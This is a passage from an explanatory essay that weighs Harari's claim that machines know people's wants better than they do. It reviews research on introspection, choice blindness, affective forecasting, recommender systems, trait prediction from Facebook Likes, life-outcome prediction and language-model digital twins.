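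*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used better methods to repeat the comparison with outsiders. In each of three studies, 300 people each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights a statistical model inferred from the choices. The correlation for each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

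People did less well at naming their method, such as whether they had counted how many attributes favoured each home or considered how large the differences were. Between 35 and 47 percent identified the whole method correctly, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. They still did better than outside observers, even though Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one person's choices and paid for accurate answers. The observers' correlations for the weights averaged only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's, and by that standard these participants were aware of a good deal.

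The task probably made introspection easier than usual. Participants knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the tables listed everything that could matter. Someone viewing a real flat may not notice how much the sunshine affects her. Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choice, reports a much worse result. Of 471 people who made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, only 12.9 percent correctly named the attribute that mattered most to their choices, and random guessing would give about 11 percent. But some of the people counted as wrong may have been right, because 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100.

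Neither study could have shown that a person knows what she wants better than a machine does, because both took the correct answer from an analysis of her choices. But Morris and colleagues show that asking her a few questions can recover much of what a model learns from 100 of her choices.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they get something they didn't choose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at once, and no more than 26 percent when the researchers also counted every later sign of suspicion.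 They justified the faces they had rejected as confidently, and in as much detail, as the faces they had chosen. Some praised features that only the rejected face had.

The experiment shows that people can lose track of which stranger's face they slightly preferred a few seconds ago, and that they can sincerely give a reason that cannot have been theirs. These findings are about how people remember and explain a choice. The trick came after the choice, so a participant may still have known what she wanted while she was looking at the two faces.

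Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran the experiment on a computer, with 41 people choosing between colour photographs and 23 choosing between faces, and swapped 8 of the 30 choices. Participants spoke up about 56 percent of the swapped photographs and 60 percent of the swapped faces. Including the swaps they later picked out from a sheet raised the totals to 92 and 72 percent. Of the 41 people shown photographs, 10 objected to the first swap, but 31 picked it out afterwards. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned, which suggests surprise. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

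The case is convincing for the photographs but weaker for the faces, where more than a third of the pairs people identified as swapped had not been. People can also more easily blame an error for a wrong picture on a screen than for a photograph someone has just handed them, so some of the original blindness was probably real. Still, Grassi and colleagues greatly weaken the claim that people are blind to their own choices. They do less to restore confidence in people's explanations, because eight of the ten participants who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen.

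Choice blindness also seems to depend on how much people care about the choice. Grassi and colleagues found that participants reported more swaps when they were confident in their choice, and they cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85 percent of the swaps. Most of the decisions Harari wants to hand to machines matter more to people than a stranger's face does.

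### Forecasting feelings

People choose partly by predicting how they will feel, which psychologists call affective forecasting. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe an "impact bias", the tendency to overestimate how strongly an event will affect one's feelings and for how long. One cause is that people think only about the event, as when football fans imagining a win forget the work deadlines that will also occupy them that week. Another is that people don't foresee how well they will come to terms with bad news. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a break-up, an election defeat or a failure to get tenure.

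Such errors don't always lead to bad choices. Suppose someone expects 10 units of pleasure from a car and 8 from a holiday. If she overestimates both by half, she still ranks them correctly. If she overestimates the car by two-thirds and the holiday by only a seventh, the car would actually give her 6 and the holiday 7, so she will buy the wrong one. Whether people rank their options correctly therefore matters more than their average error, though the average error has received most of the attention.

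In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people predicted each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, and then recorded their feelings up to nine times a day. On average they overestimated the next day's positive feelings by about 3 points out of 100 and negative feelings by about 6. Their forecasts for the whole week were worse, with negative feelings about 16 points too high. That error halved when the forecasts were compared with how people remembered the week instead of how they had felt during it. A machine that forecasts satisfaction therefore also has to choose which of the two to predict.

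The participants could tell better days from worse ones, but only roughly. When someone expected to feel 10 points more positive than usual, she felt about 3 points more positive. Each morning in a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted their reactions to it. When they expected one point more negative feeling than usual on a five-point scale, they later reported about half a point more. Moeck and colleagues call people reasonably accurate, which is fair for the average errors but generous for how well people told better experiences from worse ones.

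Other psychologists question how large the impact bias is. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes Levine and colleagues' argument that much of it comes from how researchers ask their questions. People may predict their feelings about an event quite well, but seem to exaggerate when researchers treat the prediction as being about their general feelings. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* adds that people sometimes underestimate their reactions or predict them correctly.

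A machine could easily correct even a large average bias. Subtracting 16 points from everyone's forecast of the week's negative feelings would remove the average error in the first of Moeck's studies, without using any personal data. But this correction would start from each person's own forecast and leave the ranking of her options unchanged. To give better advice on what to choose, a machine would have to identify which of her forecasts were most exaggerated. These studies also cover days, weeks and single events, so they provide little evidence about whether a person or a machine would better forecast how a marriage will feel after ten years.

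### Preferences made on the spot

All of this assumes that people already have preferences that introspection can find. Many psychologists and economists think that people often construct preferences at the moment of choice, from whatever the situation brings to mind. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Subjective Value in Multi-Attribute Pricing* describes one sign of this, the preference reversal, in which people choose a safer or smaller option over a riskier or larger one but then put a higher price on the other. If the method of asking changes the answer, it is hard to say which option they really prefer.

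A 2020 MIT lecture by the economist Frank Schilbach, *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, covers another sign, which Ariely and colleagues named "coherent arbitrariness" in 2003. In their best-known experiment, students considered whether they would buy various goods at a price formed from the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered considerably more. Yet most students still offered more for the better of two similar goods. They seem to have had a fairly settled view of which good was better, but not of how much either was worth.

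If a preference doesn't exist, neither introspection nor a machine can discover it. A model trained on someone's choices between two bets might rank the safe one first, while a model trained on the prices she gives them might rank the risky one first, and each could perfectly predict the responses it was trained on. In the stockings experiment, a machine that knew about the position effect would predict shoppers' choices better than they could explain them. That knowledge would be useful to whoever arranges the table, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden desire for the right-hand pair. Constructed preferences therefore weaken the claim that machines know what people want, but make it more plausible that someone else can influence what people choose.

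It remains unclear how long such influence lasts. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a Singaporean replication of choice blindness, participants came to prefer the faces they had been led to believe they chose, but the effect lasted minutes, not days. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which secretly swapping people's answers to a moral survey durably shifted their attitudes.

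Some preferences are firmer than this. The participants who chose homes weighed the attributes consistently enough for a simple model to describe their choices. Forming a preference while deciding also isn't always an error. A woman deciding whether to have a child may not yet have a settled answer, and when she says she wants a child, she may be partly committing herself to having one.

### What a machine has to beat

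How hard it is for a machine to know people's wants better than they do depends on the question. People are poor at explaining why they chose one of several similar things, especially if the cause was something they would never suspect, such as the item's position, so a machine need not be very accurate to do better. It would have to be more accurate about which features of a home or film matter to them, because people can report these quickly and fairly well. Their own judgment is probably hardest to beat on what they want now from options they know well. Observers usually have to ask them, and the classic experiments give little reason to think their answers are wrong. People are mediocre at predicting how they will feel later, though nobody has shown that forecasting someone's distant feelings is easy for anyone else.

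How well people know themselves also depends on the trait, as the psychologist Simine Vazire showed in 2010. She had 165 people rate their own personalities, collected ratings from their friends and from strangers, and compared all the ratings with tests of behaviour. People were the best judges of their own traits related to anxiety, which others can't easily see. Friends were better judges of traits related to intellect, probably because people want to think well of themselves and this distorts their self-ratings. All three groups did about equally well on traits such as talkativeness, which are easy to see and less flattering or threatening.

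Vazire's explanation also suggests when people may fail to know what they want now. Sexual desire is hard for others to see, so people should be the better judges of their own, but a teenager who expects disapproval has a strong motive not to recognise it. That motive would not affect an eye-tracking program, so Harari's example is a plausible case in which a machine could detect a desire before the person recognises it. Vazire's explanation gives much less reason to expect this when someone is choosing between two flats, because she has no motive to hide her preference from herself.

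## Inferring wants from clicks, purchases and ratings

A rental website usually infers which flats a woman wants from the ones she has clicked on, rather than asking her. This method, called revealed preference, treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Amazon's book recommendations, one of Harari's standard examples, work this way, as do most systems that choose what people see online. Engineers can build such a system without a theory of why people want things, because it only has to predict what they will do next.

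### From actions to a ranking

Inferring what people want starts with a table of their recorded actions, with a row for each person and a column for each item. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used a table of 58,466 Facebook users and 55,814 things they had "liked", such as bands, films and restaurants. About ten million Likes filled only 0.3 percent of the cells. An empty cell could mean that someone dislikes a band or has never heard of it.

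A common way to fill in the gaps is matrix factorisation. The system gives each person a short list of numbers, x, and each item a list of the same length, y. It predicts her response to the item by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

predicted response = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₖyₖ

Suppose each list has two numbers, and a romance has (2, 0) and a thriller (0, 2). Ana gives the romance 4 out of 5 and the thriller 1. Her first number must then be 2, because 2 × 2 = 4, and her second must be 0.5, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. Two films she has not seen have the numbers (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 1.5). Her predicted ratings for them are 3.5 and 1.75, so the system shows her the first. Ben gives the romance 1 and the thriller 4, so his numbers are (0.5, 2) and his predicted ratings for the same two films are 2.75 and 3.25. The system shows him the second.

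Nobody has to supply the films' numbers. The system starts with random lists for people and films alike, and then looks for the lists that make this total as small as possible:

sum of (actual − predicted)² + λ × (sum of all the squared numbers in the lists)

The first sum covers only the cells people have filled. The second part penalises large numbers, which keeps the system from fitting a few ratings too closely, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system fits the numbers through small corrections. If Ana's numbers start at (1, 1), her predicted rating for the romance is 2, which is 2 too low. Ignoring the penalty, the system multiplies that error by the film's numbers and by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds the result to hers. Her numbers become (1.4, 1), and the prediction rises to 2.8. The system corrects the films' numbers in the same way and repeats the process over millions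 of ratings.

Ana's numbers describe her only relative to other people who responded to the same films. Her first number doesn't measure how strongly she loves romance, because the system could double everybody's first number and halve every film's without changing any prediction. An onlooker also adds the label "romance" afterwards.

The last step is to rank the items, which on most large platforms means combining several predictions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's system as of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Someone has to decide how much each kind counts. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking post A and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, while for post B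 the chances are 5 and 3 percent. If a reply counts the same as a like, A ranks higher, by 0.11 to 0.08. If a reply counts ten times as much, B ranks higher, by 0.35 to 0.20. The right weighting depends on what the ranking is for, so more accurate predictions wouldn't settle it.

### What Facebook Likes gave away

Kosinski and his co-authors showed that the same kind of compression could reveal people's traits. They reduced each person's Likes to 100 numbers, or 30 for traits on which they had less data. They then fitted standard statistical models that linked those numbers to what the volunteers had disclosed in their profiles, surveys and psychological tests. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85 percent of the time. The figure was 88 percent for a gay and a straight man, and 75 percent for a lesbian and a straight woman. Fewer than 5 percent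 of the users classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on weaker clues, such as liking Britney Spears.

Telling which man in a gay-straight pair is gay is much easier than finding the gay men in a large group. A model that gets 88 percent of such pairs right might, at one reasonable cutoff, flag 80 percent of gay men and 20 percent of straight men. In this sample, 4.3 percent of the men were gay. Among 1,000 such men, the model would correctly flag 34 of the 43 gay men but also flag 191 of the 957 straight men, so only about 15 percent of those flagged would be gay.

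Harari believes a program could have told him he was gay when he was 14. Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from the "interested in" field of Facebook profiles, so they tested their model on men who already knew their orientation and had stated it. A similar model might still detect a desire that a teenager hasn't admitted to himself, but it would also wrongly tell many straight teenagers that they were gay.

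The results for personality were more modest. Predicted scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three main traits. The figure for openness is close to the questionnaire's own reliability, since the scores of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.50, but it is close partly because the questionnaire was unreliable. The correlation for satisfaction with life was the lowest, at 0.17, so Likes accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences between people. Harari's thesis requires machines that can work out what makes people content, and this model could barely identify who was already content.

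The slogan that computers know people better than they know themselves comes more from a second study. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou et al., 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted their scores from their Likes, and some of their Facebook friends filled in a questionnaire about them. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments. Quartz reported that the model had beaten people's "own kith and kin", but added that the traits were self-reported.

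The study can't support the slogan's conclusion, because it scored the computer against the volunteers' own answers, which the computer could at best have matched. If a man thinks he is brilliant and his Likes correctly suggest otherwise, the test would count the computer as wrong. Such cases probably exist, because Vazire found that friends judge traits related to intellect better than people judge their own. The computer may therefore have beaten friends partly because it had learned to reproduce people's flattering views of themselves.

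Youyou and her co-authors also compared how well the computer's personality scores and the volunteers' self-ratings predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's scores did better for some of these outcomes. This is evidence that a record of behaviour can hold information that a personality questionnaire misses, but it doesn't show that the computer knew the volunteers better than they knew themselves. A smoker's answers about how organised and sociable she is may predict smoking poorly, yet she knows that she smokes. To show that the computer knew her better, the researchers would have had to ask her about the outcome itself, preferably one that hadn't happened yet.

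### When behaviour misleads

Predicting what someone will click could still be a good way to find out what she wants if people mostly clicked on what they wanted. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why this inference can fail, using the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that he will move it somewhere else. If she had finished the salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

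They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. A reflective side of her decides whether to open the app and would like to leave once she has had enough. An impulsive side reacts to each item and sometimes keeps her there. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value to her of an item she still wants to see.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time that an item takes.
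- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance, after each item, that her impulsive side moves on to the next one regardless.

Once the reflective side has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but each still costs her W. On average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

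Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With p at zero, she views 5 items per session and gains 5. The platform then tries new content, and her sessions grow to 9 items. If the new content holds her interest for longer, so that q has risen to 8/9, she now gains 9. If it is merely harder to put down, so that p has risen to 0.8, she gains only 1. The platform records 9 items in both cases. If it keeps raising p, her sessions reach 10 items and she gains nothing. Any further increase makes her quit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

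Compelling content isn't always bad for her, since people often enjoy what grips them. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, her gain is greatest at p = 0.5, where she views 6 items and gains 6. But a platform that maximises viewing would push p to about 0.9, where she would view between 13 and 14 items and gain nothing.

The platform's only goal in this model is to make her happy, but it fails because it treats longer sessions as a sign of happiness. A loyal machine that learns her wants from her behaviour can therefore work against her as steadily as a disloyal one. Loyalty determined when a machine would do better to overrule someone, but it does not remove this danger. A browser plug-in that reordered her feed on her behalf would have the same problem if it had only her clicks to go on.

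The argument is theoretical and assumes that a person's reflective judgment about what she wants is correct. That is often plausible for someone still scrolling at two in the morning, but less plausible for a man who thinks he ought to prefer documentaries and happily watches football every evening.

Milli's group looked for such a gap on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each, the ten that Twitter's engagement ranking put first and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. The recent tweets served as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

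Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the other political side. Users also felt somewhat worse about that side after reading them. Twitter's earlier experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological one, so by revealed preference they favour it. But when Milli and colleagues asked users, the users did not prefer the political tweets it picked.

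The researchers also simulated a third timeline from the collected tweets that each user said she valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's views, so stated preferences are not clearly the better guide. People may say they want less anger because it is the respectable answer, and a quick rating of a tweet is far from what they would endorse after informed thought. The audit does show that two reasonable measures of what people want can give different results for the same tweets, so a system that predicts one very well may do badly on the other.

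### Attraction between two people

David Stillwell, who worked on both studies of Likes, told Quartz that automated personality judgments could change how people choose "whom to marry, hire, or elect as president". Harari also often uses choosing a spouse as an example. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) reports the most careful test of whether a machine can help with that choice, an attempt to predict which people would be attracted to each other at speed-dating events.

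The researchers studied 350 students in two groups. Each student filled in a half-hour questionnaire on personality, values, well-being and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later they had four-minute dates with about 12 people of the opposite sex and rated their desire for each on a nine-point scale. The researchers split every rating into parts. Suppose the average rating is 5, Mia gives her dates 6 on average, and Tom's dates give him 4. Mia is one point keener than average and Tom is one point less popular, so she should give him a 5. If she gives him an 8, the extra 3 points are her particular desire for Tom. A dating service has to predict this part to offer a match made for her.

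Joel's team used random forests, which combine the predictions of thousands of decision trees. This method can find combinations that nobody thought to look for, such as a trait that appeals only to people with low self-esteem. The models explained 5 to 18 percent of the differences in how keen people were in general and 18 to 27 percent of the differences in how popular they were. For one person's particular desire for another, the figures ranged from −4.6 to 1.3 percent. A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing the same average for every pair. When the researchers trained a model on the first group and tested it on the second, its predictions of particular desire correlated with the real ratings at −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

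The method itself wasn't the problem, because it explained 16 to 29 percent of particular desire when Joel and colleagues gave it the students' impressions from just after each date. The best predictor was how much chemistry the students felt, which is close to a measure of desire itself.

A machine might still do better. About 1,000 pairs in each group is too few to detect hundreds of tiny effects, and the researchers say finding them could take many thousands of participants. The model also had no photographs, messages or records of whom these people had liked before. And the students were close in age and background, so the model couldn't use the fact that 20-year-olds mostly want to date other 20-year-olds.

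The machine only has to predict attraction better than the people themselves, though, and they couldn't predict it well either. Joel's team cite earlier findings that women who say they want an extraverted man are no more attracted than other women to the extraverted men they meet. Before a date, then, neither the questionnaire nor a woman's stated ideals can predict which man will attract her. After four minutes with him she has a fairly good idea, but the machine still needs that information from her.

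Later research mostly supports this explanation. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* followed people from the same two sets of speed dates and from a third study in Toronto. The strongest predictors of later dating were first impressions of how desirable someone was to everybody and how well the two people suited each other. *A Critical Review of the Literature* describes a machine-learning study by Eastwick and others that tracked 208 single people and 1,065 potential partners over seven months. What people reported about a particular partner predicted their interest in that partner much better than their own personalities did. A dating app that asks users about each date could use these findings, but they don't help a service that promises to find the right person before anyone has met.

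### How a life turns out

Harari also asks who should choose a person's career or school, which depends on predicting events years ahead. The largest organised attempt at this kind of prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Using data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including their school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple benchmark model, and the teams tended to make errors on the same families, whatever technique they used.

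To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age nine, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The scale uses squared errors, so the typical error was only about 10 percent smaller than from guessing the average. Simple accuracy would have hidden how weak such predictions are. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a later reanalysis, notes that only 6 percent of the families in the training data had faced eviction. A program that always predicted "no eviction" would be right 94 percent of the time without identifying any of those families.

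Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back and interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

error = variation among people whose data are identical + error in estimating those people's average

Suppose two children give the same answers to every question, but one ends up with a grade average of 2 and the other with 4. The best prediction for both is 3, which leaves an average squared error of 1 that no algorithm can remove using those answers. Predicting 3.5 for both would add 0.25 to that error.

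The interviews suggest some sources of the first kind of error. Bella's father died between the last survey and the exam, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles spent one term attending his online school from the basement, where he played video games, and reported an average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. Lola did better than the algorithm expected, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which no survey question covered. These are explanations after the fact, and Nisbett and Wilson gave good reasons to be wary of people's accounts of why things happened to them. Still, no amount of earlier data would have revealed an event like the death of Bella's father.

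Asking more questions would let an algorithm distinguish children who now look identical, but it would also make the average outcome for each kind of child harder to estimate unless the number of children grew too. Lundberg and colleagues think companies' digital records might cover far more people in far more detail, though the details may be less useful than survey answers. They expect prediction to work better when the outcome comes very soon after the data are collected, or when an earlier value of the same outcome is a good guide to the next.

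A recommender usually has both advantages, because it uses thousands of someone's earlier clicks to predict what she will click in the next few seconds. It has neither when predicting marriages or careers, so its success with clicks gives little reason to expect success there. But Bella, at nine, could not have foreseen her father's death either, and the Challenge never compared the algorithms' predictions with the families' own.

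Richer data have since produced better results for some outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. This may be partly because an essay is a sample of its writer's ability, which changes slowly. A good forecast of how far someone will get in education would be useful to her when choosing a course, but it would not show whether she would be glad to have taken it.

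## Language models that imitate particular people

A digital twin is a language model set up to answer or choose as one particular person would, whatever the question. This is more ambitious than predicting a single fact about someone, such as how far she will get in education. Anyone with an accurate twin of her could find out what she thinks of a loan offer or a candidate without her knowing. Such a model is closer to what Harari has in mind than a system that ranks films.

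### Building a twin

Researchers start by collecting material from the person, such as an interview, survey answers or old messages. The simplest method is to paste this material into a language model's prompt and tell the model to answer as that person. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the person's past answers or on those of many people. They then ask the model questions that the person has answered separately, and measure how closely its answers match the person's.

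The best-known test of such imitation is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their childhoods, families, work and views on current issues. The researchers put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt, then asked the model 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The model picked the participant's own answer 68.85 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random guessing.

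### Dividing by self-consistency

People don't always agree with themselves, so Park's team had the participants answer everything again two weeks later. They matched 81.25 percent of their earlier answers. The researchers used this to correct the twins' scores:

normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person / person's agreement with herself

In round numbers, if a twin agrees with someone 68 percent of the time and she agrees with herself 80 percent of the time, the twin scores 68/80, or 85 percent. Twins given only a few demographic facts scored 71 percent on this measure. Twins still scored 79 percent after the researchers randomly deleted four-fifths of each interview transcript, so even short interviews helped.

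The correction is reasonable, because the score shouldn't penalize a twin for failing to predict an answer that a participant gave on a whim. But even a score of 100 percent would not show that the twin knows her better than she knows herself, because its predictions are checked against her own answers, as in the study of Facebook Likes. The repeat session doesn't solve this problem, since it measures how consistent her answers are, not how well she knows herself.

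A twin can score above 100 percent just by avoiding the random slips of the person it imitates. Suppose she has a settled view on a yes-or-no question and reports it correctly nine times in ten, slipping at random the rest of the time. If she is asked twice, her answers agree when she reports her view both times or slips both times, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. A twin that always gives her settled view matches her first answer 90 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or about 110 percent.

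The measure also rewards answers that are easy to guess. In a 2026 revision of the study, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, always choosing the commonest answer to each question would have been right 59.3 percent of the time. The participants' self-consistency was 79.5 percent, so someone who knew nothing about any of them would have a normalised accuracy of 75 percent. A stricter measure counts only the improvement on that guess:

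share of gap closed = (twin − commonest answer) / (self-consistency − commonest answer)

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
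| The person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic twin captured almost nothing about the individuals, despite its respectable normalised accuracy. The twins with interviews and survey answers captured a good deal, though less than their 92 percent score suggests.

### The average person and the individual

A model can predict people well on average while being unable to tell them apart. Suppose the average rating of a proposal is 60 out of 100, and Clara gives it 70 while David gives it 50. A model that predicts 60 for both is off by 10 points each time. A second model predicts 85 for Clara and 65 for David. It is off by 15 points each time, but it correctly predicts that Clara's rating is 20 points higher than David's. The first model has the lower average error, even though it predicts no difference between them.

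To create *Twin-2K-500*, the main public dataset for building twins, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, knowledge, reasoning and economic preferences, then repeated 88 of them in a final session. These included classic experiments on biased judgment and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. Twins built from the other answers were about 72 percent accurate on the repeated questions, which is 88 percent of the participants' own consistency between the two times they answered.

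Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared the twins, which had hundreds of facts about each participant, with a predictor that gives everyone the average answer of the other participants. By their reconstruction of the scoring, the twins reached 89.0 percent of the participants' self-consistency, and the average answer reached 92.6 percent. The comparison slightly favors the average answer, because the twins had no access to other people's answers to the same questions, but the average still scored higher without distinguishing between people.

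To see what the twins were missing, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts:

answer = average answer + lasting personal difference + noise

Because people had answered the questions twice, about four weeks apart, the researchers could separate lasting differences from noise. Lasting differences made up 61 percent of the variation around the average answers. A small part of this was a general tendency, such as giving high ratings to everything. Most of it was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but cilantro less. The twins recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent.

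Asking someone once therefore revealed far more about her peculiarities than having a language model infer them from her other answers. This was partly because the records were limited, since a personality questionnaire is a poor guide to whether somebody will buy a particular product. But the model also seems to have used the records poorly. When Ahn's team trained a simple statistical model on the same records and on other participants' answers to each question, it explained 15 percent of the variation around the average, compared with the twin's 5 percent.

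Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), who built the dataset, reached a similar conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* when they tested the twins on new material. They invited the original participants back for 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a participant would share an article or apply for a job. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

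Correlation across people is a better measure of whether twins can tell people apart, because giving everyone the same answer doesn't raise it. The full twins' correlation with their human counterparts averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic twins, so the extra data helped them rank people only a little. Park's team reported much higher correlations in 2024, but Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by giving high answers to the questions that get high answers from nearly everybody.

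The twins also tended to answer like a well-informed assistant. They usually gave the correct answer when a question had one, even when their human counterparts didn't. Their answers were more accepting of hiring algorithms than people's were, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. The twins were most accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Mill's worry about applying general rules to unusual people evidently applies to the twins, even though each had a long record of the person it was meant to imitate.

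### Centaur

If ordinary assistants are too rational to imitate people, researchers could train a model directly on human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the choices of 60,092 participants, and trained the model to predict each choice. In a typical experiment, someone repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and learns which pays better.

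For the main test, the researchers held back a tenth of the participants. From each one's session so far, Centaur assigned a probability to every possible next choice. Its score was the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, ordinary Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists designed for particular experiments 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent for the actual choice. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama when the experiment had a new cover story or a third slot machine.

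The 2026 paper *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* raises theoretical objections to treating this success as a sign that Centaur works the way a mind does. Those objections matter for psychology, but less for Harari, whose thesis requires only accurate predictions. The bigger problem for his thesis is that Centaur isn't a digital twin. Most of its skill comes from regularities in how thousands of other people behave, and it learns about a particular participant only from her earlier choices in the same session. It is good evidence that a machine can predict someone's next choice in a familiar kind of task, but not that the machine has learned much about that person.

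A larger follow-up, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), used experiments with 208,021 participants to test whether personal facts help language models predict individual choices. It gave several models each person's age, education, nationality, diagnoses and questionnaire scores where available. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted choices, with changes from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, even in experiments on development, where age should matter. These facts are much less detailed than a two-hour interview, so the result counts against twins built from basic profiles more than against twins in general.

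The same study found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people, and that this gap is wider in newer generations of models. That may explain why Peng's twins were so sensible. Training can also make a model better at predicting people, as it did with Centaur, which beat its base model on new tasks. But the twins that Peng's team built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur's underlying model is older or the questions came in an unfamiliar format.

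### Newer models and longer histories

Better models have so far improved the poor results less than one might expect, though results could still improve as models advance and people leave longer records. Peng's team tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but got their best results from the older GPT-4.1. Park's interview twins went from 68.85 percent agreement in the original study to only 69.4 percent with Claude Opus 5.5, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the participants' measured self-consistency also changed between the versions. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised agreement by more than three points, so the material seems to have mattered more than the model.

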